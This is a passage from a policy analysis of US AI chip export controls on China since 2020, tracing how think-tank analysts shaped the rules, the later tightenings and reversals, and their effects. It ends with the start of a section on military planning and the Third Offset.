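Later evidence did not support the idea that compute had stopped mattering. According to CNAS, DeepSeek and Alibaba have acknowledged that chip shortages hurt them. CAISI found that an American model matched R1's ability at 35% lower cost. Fifteen months after R1, CAISI placed DeepSeek's new flagship about eight months behind, though this estimate is not directly comparable with Raschka's 130 days.

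Analysts still disagree about how much R1 itself mattered. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas CNAS reports that more than 20 large state-owned companies began integrating it within weeks. Companies can install a model without getting much from it, so both accounts could be largely true.

A similar, smaller episode followed in July 2026. On 20 July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The British and American test came three days later, and Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the best American models at hacking. On Raschka's general measure, the gap narrowed from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for its successor, but not until November.

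## From research papers to the chip export controls of October 2022

China's shortage of AI chips results partly from a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. The rule stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China and restricted the machines, software and parts that China would need to make its own. Several of the officials who designed the rule had written about chip controls as think-tank analysts two years earlier, so it is a good case for testing whether national security analysts can change policy.

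Analysts influenced a decision if they could reach the people who made it, their ideas or wording appear in it, the result matches what they asked for, and the government would probably have acted differently without them. Analysts can pass the first three tests without having any influence if they recommend what officials already plan to do. Only the fourth test separates influence from agreement, and it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what the government would otherwise have done.

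### The chokepoint idea

In February 2020 CSET published *Agile Alliances*, by Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020), which listed ten things the United States could do about AI with its allies. Many were cooperative, such as sharing weather data and funding research on privacy. The third was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". China was importing more than $260 billion of chips a year and could not make the most advanced ones. Imbrie and his co-authors, who included Tarun Chhabra, wanted export controls that would keep China dependent on imported AI chips. They named the Netherlands and Japan as partners for controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

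Two months later the Brookings Institution published a more detailed version, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), which showed how few companies could still make the best chips. In 2019, 94 companies could make, or planned to make, chips with transistors of 180 nanometres (nm) or smaller, but only three could do so at 5 nm. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China had about 2%.

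Khan and Flynn wanted those three governments to block all exports to China of lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nm or below. Exporters already needed licences for such machines, but governments usually granted them. Khan and Flynn estimated that tighter controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if advanced chips were given more weight. They assumed that China would lose all its production at 45 nm or below, which would happen only if all three governments kept refusing licences and Chinese firms found no substitutes.

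They thought the democracies should keep selling China the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use and refuse only the armed forces and the surveillance agencies. A Chinese company that can buy a good foreign chip has little reason to buy a worse Chinese one, so these sales would deprive China's own factories of customers. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also recommended limiting China's access to what it needs to make chips while keeping it dependent on imported ones.

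Ben Buchanan, another CSET analyst, explained why chips mattered for AI. In the summer of 2020 he wrote in Foreign Affairs that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that policymakers were neglecting the third. In the essay's opening, which is on CSET's website, he called computing power "a powerful point of leverage between nations". He later said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that research published that year had given mathematical support to the idea that more computing power makes AI better. GPT-3, released in May, was further evidence.

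Like CSET, the think tank CNAS worked on chip export controls. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), which CNAS published, used the chip industry to argue that the leading democracies needed a new approach to high-end technology exports. NSCAI took up the idea in its final report of March 2021, which recommended coordinating controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. The commissioners warned that if a rival beat the United States in semiconductors over the long term, it could gain the advantage in every kind of warfare.

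### From the think tanks to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had joined the Biden administration. So had Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI. They worked at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. During the presidential transition, they already had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment.

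Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had created a new NSC directorate for technology, as he explained in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*. Chhabra coordinated technology policy there, and McGuire was a deputy senior director. Buchanan remembers that Sullivan listened to a small group with strong views about computing power while most of Washington was thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. At one meeting, a skeptic told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that they were dealing with practice.

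The plan began with equipment and grew to include AI chips, and it was well advanced by the end of 2021. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why the United States should not do the same to Russia. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow and "use a scalpel", although his general instruction on economic and technological competition with China was "go for the jugular". He had approved the controls by early 2022.

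By then the aim had changed from keeping China dependent on foreign chips to denying it the best ones, partly because attempts to sell chips to Chinese civilians but not to the Chinese military had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, one of these centres, the National University of Defense Technology, got the processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Khan and Flynn's plan to sell chips only for peaceful use would have faced the same problem.

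The officials also rejected the older policy of staying about two generations ahead. Chhabra argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that this policy dated from after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival. The officials wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's most powerful chip, the H100, which was about to enter full production.

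Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and China responded with large military exercises. A former official told The Wire China that these events did not cause the controls but made it easier to act quickly. In August, the US government also told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

Sullivan announced the new aim on 16 September at a summit held by SCSP, the think tank that grew out of NSCAI. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer, called the speech transformational. Two weeks later, Chhabra explained the strategy at an event, and Brookings (2022) published the transcript.

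Officials have said little publicly about who opposed the rule inside the government. One former Commerce official said Chhabra's team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" under existing law. The clearest sign of resistance came the following year, when the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one it already sold there, and the White House and three other agencies refused.

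### What the rule covered

The rule did not formally ban anything. It required licences and told most applicants to expect a refusal. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, divide it into five parts, which cover AI chips, chipmaking machines, help from Americans, parts for Chinese-made machines, and supercomputers. The main technical thresholds were:

| Product | Threshold |
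|---|---|
| AI chips | At least 300 trillion operations a second, and a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| Factories making logic chips, which do calculations | 16/14 nm or smaller, or three-dimensional transistors |
| Factories making DRAM, or short-term memory | 18 nm or smaller |
| Factories making NAND, or long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

An AI chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, one on computing performance and one on connection speed. Developers train large models on many chips that constantly exchange results, so connection speed separated data-centre chips from those in games consoles. But requiring both conditions meant that a chip performing 1,000 trillion operations a second needed no licence if its connections ran at 500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon used this gap to sell China the A800 and the H800, and DeepSeek later trained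 V3 on the H800. Buchanan now thinks the officials should have used performance density, the measure they adopted in 2023, from the start.

Factories in Asia make Nvidia's chips, so ordinary export controls would not have covered them. The officials therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Rasser and Wolf point out that every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so every advanced AI chip came under American control, whoever designed it.

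The thresholds for factories were meant to reduce China's existing chipmaking capacity as well as stop it from advancing. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had begun mass production at 14 nm only in 2022, eight years after Intel, and CSIS concluded that the United States was trying to shut that production line down. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed licences to service machines at the most advanced Chinese factories. Advanced machines need constant maintenance, so this requirement affected production lines that were already running.

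Experts disagree about how the October 2022 rule treated memory chips. CSIS lists DRAM and NAND among the thresholds for equipment sales, while Rasser and Wolf say the rule had no controls on machines used specifically for advanced memory. They may be describing different provisions. The rule restricted supplies and services to factories that made advanced memory, and it could do so without listing memory-specific machines.

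Rasser and Wolf also explain that the rule was new in law in covering ordinary commercial products because they could help China develop weapons. The United States had already refused for decades to export to China anything designed for weapons or anything it knew would go into them. Within weeks of the new rule, American engineers and executives in China's chip industry resigned or moved to other jobs, and China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 40% in November, according to the American Journal of International Law's *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023).

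### The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

The equipment controls had an obvious weakness. Rasser and Wolf thought Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes for the American machines within months. White House officials had been discussing this with both governments since Biden's inauguration without reaching agreement. The Dutch did not accept that 16/14 nm was the right threshold, and Japan had little reason to act without them.

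The United States imposed its controls before its allies did. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, called the rule "a down payment" that showed the allies America was willing to accept losses itself. In January 2023 Sullivan received his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest house in Washington. He gave them three arrows stitched together on white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month, both countries had agreed to follow.

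The Netherlands and Japan did not adopt every American restriction. Their companies could still service equipment at advanced Chinese factories, while American companies no longer could. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez maintains that the three countries came close to parity and that the allies did restrict major repairs. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI but was obviously following the United States. By his account, the Japanese government could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with Washington.

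### Whether the analysts got what they asked for

The analysts easily pass the test of access because they became the officials who wrote the policy, but that also makes the test less informative. Once Khan worked at the White House, his advice carried the authority of his job, and nobody can say how much influence the same advice would have had if he had stayed at CSET.

Buchanan says that many of the group had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, and the papers do focus on equipment, chokepoints and the two allies, Japan and the Netherlands. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were the most influential institutions outside government on this subject. Buchanan has a reason to claim credit, and Allen is a fellow analyst who approved of the rule, but the dates of the papers support their accounts. The choice of allies is weaker evidence, because anyone who asked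 where the machines came from would have named the same two countries.

The result matches the recommendations much less closely than the story of analysts going into government would suggest:

| Subject | What the 2020 papers wanted | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nm or below | Restrict American machines for logic chips at 16/14 nm or below |
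| AI chips | Keep selling them for peaceful commercial use | Refuse the most advanced ones to everyone in China |
| Allies | Act together | Act alone, then reach an agreement in January 2023 |
| Aim | Keep China dependent on imports | Keep as large a lead as possible |

The rule covered fewer chipmaking machines than Khan and Flynn had wanted. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made with an older type of lithography machine, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The 45 nm limit that Khan and Flynn had proposed would have covered that type and so may have hindered SMIC, although SMIC might still have used machines it already owned.

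The rule went well beyond the papers on AI chips, ending sales that Khan and Flynn had wanted to protect. They had worried that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. The government hoped to stop those chipmakers from serving their new customers by also restricting design software, machines and parts, but this strategy differed from the one in the papers. The analysts influenced the rule less through their publications than through their knowledge and their freedom to reconsider their views once in office.

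### Huawei, the military and Sullivan

The first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, which *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) describes as an attempt to starve the company of semiconductors. The attempt was clumsy because companies often make American-designed chips outside the United States, where the restrictions did not apply. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, and that December it blacklisted SMIC. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machine. Reuters reported that pressure in January 2020, before either of the CSET analysts' papers on chokepoints appeared. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision as a good start.

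This is strong evidence that some controls would have come anyway. Estevez sees continuity between the two administrations. McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts had realised there was a chokepoint, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to exploit it. But the Huawei measures applied to named companies, and a blacklist does not lead naturally to a rule that covers every customer in China. Rhodium Group's *Running Target* treats the restrictions on Nvidia and its competitor AMD as a move beyond controls on named companies.

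Military concerns better explain the rule's breadth. If civilian buyers pass chips to the armed forces, the only reliable way to keep chips from the armed forces is to refuse all buyers. An official could reach that conclusion without any theory about AI. The Commerce Department justified the rule by pointing to nuclear weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Estevez, who had spent his career in defence, compared access to the best chips to having better radar.

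Chhabra says that language models were a big focus in 2022, but that weapons design was the easiest use for people to understand. He adds that chips for weapons design were a real concern, but that this work did not need enough of them for export controls to affect it much. Buchanan insists that everything in the official justification was true and that the policy made sense without any assumption about AGI. Both can be right. The thresholds do not show which use mattered more, because supercomputers that model weapons also need fast connections between chips. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and thinks the controls are really about economic competition.

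The remaining explanation is that Sullivan already wanted this kind of policy and hired people who could write it. He says he believed from the beginning that competition with China and the intersection of technology and national security would define the period. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, names him as an architect of the controls. The instructions the analysts received during the transition also suggest that their superiors were looking for such a plan.

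However, an official who believes that technology matters still has to know which chips to restrict, at what speed, and how to apply the restrictions to a factory in Taiwan. Sullivan needed people who could answer those questions, and in 2021 few people in Washington were working on them. Without the analysts, the government would probably have blacklisted more Chinese companies, kept up the pressure on ASML and perhaps restricted more equipment. It seems much less likely that it would have banned AI chip sales to all of China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT got the whole government's attention. Someone might well have proposed a ban after that, but by then Chinese companies could have been buying H100s for months.

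## Chip controls since 2023 and the limits of the analysts' influence

The officials who wrote the October 2022 rule had been analysts themselves, so that case is weak evidence about whether officials follow the advice of analysts outside government. Since then the American government has changed its chip controls many times, sometimes as most national security analysts wanted and sometimes against their advice. The reversals are the most useful evidence of how much influence the analysts have, because their arguments stayed much the same while the policy changed.

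### The tightenings of 2023 and 2024

Analysts who supported the controls wanted to stop Nvidia from selling China the A800 and H800, the chips that the 2022 rule had not covered. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, asked the government not to add restrictions, but the Commerce Department added them that October.

The new rule dropped the connection-speed test and required a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is its speed, about 1,979 trillion operations a second, multiplied by the 8 bits in each number it handles. A second test, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, which stops companies from avoiding the limit by selling many small, efficient chips.

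The 2023 rule also required licences for chip exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It did so because officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad or building data centres there through shell companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). The Emirati company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment.

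In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking machine to China, and blacklisted 140 companies and other organisations. Analysts had asked for most of this. American toolmakers and the Japanese and Dutch governments had resisted, and they won some concessions. The department exempted Japanese and Dutch machines from its new controls on foreign-made goods and left ChangXin, a leading Chinese memory maker, off the blacklist. Chinese companies also had months to stockpile memory while the governments talked.

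Both tightenings went the analysts' way, but Chhabra and Buchanan were still working in the White House. A better test came when they left.

### The diffusion rule

A week before Biden's term ended in January 2025, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited AI chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while adversaries remained almost completely cut off. Each country in the middle group could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if it reached an agreement with Washington. Large American cloud companies could build data centers in most of these countries without seeking permission each time if they met security standards. They had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

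Most China hawks supported the rule. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defended its approach in the Wall Street Journal. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against it, arguing that countries facing limits would buy from Huawei instead. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone export many. Carnegie thought much of the concept sound but pointed out that India and almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle group.

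Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and American allies. Two days after the announcement, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment to the department with six recommendations for strengthening the rule.

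Other analysts adjusted their advice. In July, CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies, so it paired stricter enforcement with partnerships abroad. By then Trump had agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That is ten times what the diffusion rule's basic limit would have allowed the country through 2027, although companies with special approval could have exceeded that limit. CNAS supported the Gulf deals if they came with safeguards, and quoted Trump's science adviser on the duty to promote American technology. Its analysts had reasons of their own and may have been persuaded on the merits, but in this case their advice came after the policy.

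### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP was 2,368, just under a second threshold of 2,400. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. Many analysts wanted to ban it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

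The ban lasted three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company said the government would grant the licences. Officials linked the change to a trade truce in which China had resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Pottinger, wrote to the commerce secretary asking him to restore the ban. Instead, in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also fitted badly with the reason for the controls, because taking a share of the revenue would not stop a chip from helping the Chinese military.

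Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as an H20, so opponents of H20 sales had a much stronger reason to oppose these. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing export licences for such chips by default and began judging each application separately.

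This is the analysts' clearest defeat, but it led to few legal exports to China of the chips that worried them. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), though it still earned $2.4 billion in the previous quarter from selling China less advanced chips.

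### The remote access rule

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them abroad. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that giant data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. This was mostly legal, and Parekh argues that it was largely a system the American government had chosen. Biden's officials had tried to deal with this problem in 2023. CNAS had named keeping China away from American and allied computing power as one of three policy aims.

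The government acted in November 2026, during a scandal over chips reaching China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group study of American controls published that December, recounts the scandal. Leaks drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export control bureau. The department had also put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and others had pressed for it. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November.

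The new rule came out on 15 November, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control bureau, announced it in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI.)

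American export law applies to goods, software and technology that cross borders, and renting out a computer does not move its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore regulates how the chips will be used when they are exported. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

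"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, less than a hundredth of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus. If a Malaysian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, the total is about 7.9 million TPP and the rule does not apply. If the developer later rents another 300, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the data centre needs a licence, even though it bought its chips legally and for other customers. The company would still need a licence if it split the 800 chips between sites in Malaysia and Thailand but ran the two sites as one, because the limit covers linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster.

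Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case, so it could still allow a good deal of renting. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.

A separate requirement covers shipments of advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule. Like the diffusion rule, the new rule treats American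 cloud companies more leniently than local ones in countries where diversion is a concern, but it does so in five countries instead of most of the world.

Analysts can claim that the government adopted their diagnosis, but it had heard that diagnosis for at least three years and issued the rule only after the first leaks, within about a week. A regulation this detailed takes longer than a week to draft, and Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected some of the rule's changes. The scandal therefore probably explains the timing better than the content. It also weakened the rule's main opponents. Nvidia lost its chief executive for a time when Huang resigned at the board's request, and the Commerce Department lost control of its own rule.

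Nvidia recovered quickly, and it had a kind of access to a president that no think tank has. The board brought Huang back on 23 November, and *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the company had given $25 million towards Trump's ballroom.

### The bills before Congress

Analysts and their allies in Congress have also tried to write controls into law, which a president cannot reverse as easily as a regulation. In 2025 they failed to pass the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing it.

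Three bills followed in 2026:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving the allies 150 days to match American controls |

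The MATCH Act would narrow the servicing gap left by the 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. Negotiators have softened the bill so that a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three bills, and in July the Senate moved to add them to the defence bill. Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). A former congressional aide called Nvidia the biggest opponent of both the Overwatch and Chip Security acts (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). The allegations in that title are espionage claims from the November scandal, which Elon Musk and David Sacks, a Trump technology adviser, have publicly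 doubted. A trade group that includes Nvidia argued that the bills would damage American competitiveness.

Industry's technical objections also weakened somewhat. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, has since said that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation and wants the bill to pass, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use software that can track its processors.

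Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the bills for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defence bill. The bills are not yet law, but if they pass, Congress will have given analysts much of what Trump refused them in 2025, and a scandal the analysts did not cause will have helped.

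### How much reaches China anyway

Some restricted chips reach China despite the controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. That is over five times the power supply of the Horinger campus, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt than Huawei's.

Part of their evidence comes from customs statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The gap arises because Taiwan lists where a server goes first, while China lists where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. This trade is not necessarily illegal, since the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are more suspicious, because servers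 in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The researchers estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Their firm sells detailed versions of these data, and outsiders cannot check its private sources. But Huang himself told the Senate on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He and his company had denied that any smuggling was happening until prosecutors brought charges in 2025.

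The November rule leaves at least one legal route open. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

With leaks on this scale, Chinese progress since 2022 cannot settle what strict enforcement would achieve.

### Deny or sell

Rhodium Group tries to answer that question with two scenarios. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress stop smuggling, control renting and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In 2027, the American total is 6 times the Chinese one in the first scenario and 12 times in the second. After that, the result depends heavily on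 how many chips China can make for itself.

| Policy | American advantage, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output stays weak | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement reduces China's computing power in 2030 by the equivalent of 13 or 14% of the American total, whether Chinese production is weak or strong, assuming the American total does not depend on the policy. If production is weak, enforcement cuts China's computing power from 20% of the American total to about 6%. If production is strong, the cut is from 33% to 20%. The ratios make enforcement look far more effective when production is weak because China then has less computing power to begin with.

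Huang opposes tighter controls because he thinks they would speed up China's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American technology. Sacks argued in 2025 that refusing to sell chips to China would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Huang and Sacks are closer to the analysts' early papers than either side usually admits, since Khan and Flynn also wanted to keep selling China AI chips, but only while cutting off the machines that Chinese factories needed to make their own.

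Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the case for selling chips to China. If Huang is completely right that Chinese production would grow strongly under strict controls but stay weak if America sells, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger advantage in the meantime. If he is only partly right, strict enforcement would also leave the United States with a larger advantage in 2030. The case for selling therefore depends on what happens after 2030, when American controls could no longer constrain a self-sufficient China, or on the money and influence that sales bring before then.

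It is uncertain how much influence the United States gains by selling chips to China. Chinese companies clearly want American chips, since they have gone to great lengths to rent and smuggle them. But their government has decided to do without them where it can, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them. A supplier gains leverage by being able to stop deliveries, and Beijing has been preparing for a cutoff since the Huawei sanctions of 2019.

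Wessner (2026) takes a third view in the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in American innovation. The possible delay can be roughly calculated from an estimate, cited by CNAS, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, doubling the American advantage in computing power from 6 times to 12 would set a Chinese developer back by about eight months, if nothing else changed. It would also leave China with half as much computing power for running its models, and better methods would only partly make up for that.

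Whether an eight-month delay justifies the drawbacks of the controls depends on how AI develops. Rhodium describes Anthropic and many hawks as believing that the United States has a short period in which to use its computing lead for recursive self-improvement, and that it can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. For them, a large advantage in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens in 2030. Huang expects AI to develop gradually, in which case an eight-month delay matters much less and a strong Chinese chip industry matters much more. National security analysts have no special expertise on this question, although their advice on controls increasingly depends on it.

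Rhodium does not expect Washington to commit fully to either policy. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and technology executives' changing standing with Trump will keep the government between the two, while Beijing continues to build its own chip industry.

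## How the framing enters military planning

Military planning determines what the American armed forces buy and how they expect to fight. Analysts who want to change it face a slower process than the one behind the 2022 chip export controls, which were meant to hold China back. A few determined officials can produce a regulation, but building a new kind of force takes several consecutive budgets, and Congress has to pass each one.

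### From a rival to a budget

The Pentagon's planning system dates to Robert McNamara's time as secretary of defense in the 1960s and has roughly four steps. Officials decide which rivals matter most, write scenarios for wars against them, work out what the forces would need in those wars, and request the money. In practice the steps overlap, and the services often defend weapons they already have. But a new main rival can still change all the later steps, since an army equipped to fight insurgents in Afghanistan is of limited use against China's navy.

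Taiwan is the standard scenario for a war with China. In a war game that CSIS published in January 2023, players fought a Chinese invasion of the island 24 times. The invasion usually failed, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the Americans ran out of their best long-range anti-ship missile within about a week. Buying more was the obvious remedy, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the spending bill for fiscal year 2027, lists $1.5 billion for extra quantities of that missile and a related one. Naval planners already knew how many missiles they had, so the game probably added to existing pressure to buy more rather than starting it.

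Outside analysts can contribute to each step. Congress appoints commissions to review the national defence strategy, which names the rivals. RAND and other institutes design scenarios and war games, often under contract. Think tanks publish papers on the weapons a future war would require, and analysts take their proposals to the congressional staff who write the budget laws. The analysts' judgements matter because the threat is always open to argument. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes debates over weapons funding partly to differing views of threats, strategy and requirements.

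Officials now give other reasons besides China for what they buy. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress in April that its top priority was defending the homeland, in line with the 2026 defence strategy, and that its request also dealt with shortfalls exposed by Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among four adversaries, but it also draws on the year's fighting. The large number of drones in the budget therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the influence of analysts who study China.

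### From a CNAS paper to the Third Offset

In January 2014 Robert Work, then head of CNAS, and his colleague Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. They argued that unmanned and increasingly autonomous systems would become central to war, and that rivals would be able to get much of the technology too because companies were developing it for civilian customers. Work became deputy secretary of defense a few months later, and that November Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third "offset".

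An offset is a technical advantage that makes up for a rival's greater numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it developed the guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft that it later used against Iraq. Work wanted the third offset to come from AI and autonomy, mainly through machines working with people. For example, software might sort sensor data while an officer decides what to do, or a pilot might direct several uncrewed aircraft. The budget request for fiscal year 2017 included plans to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years.

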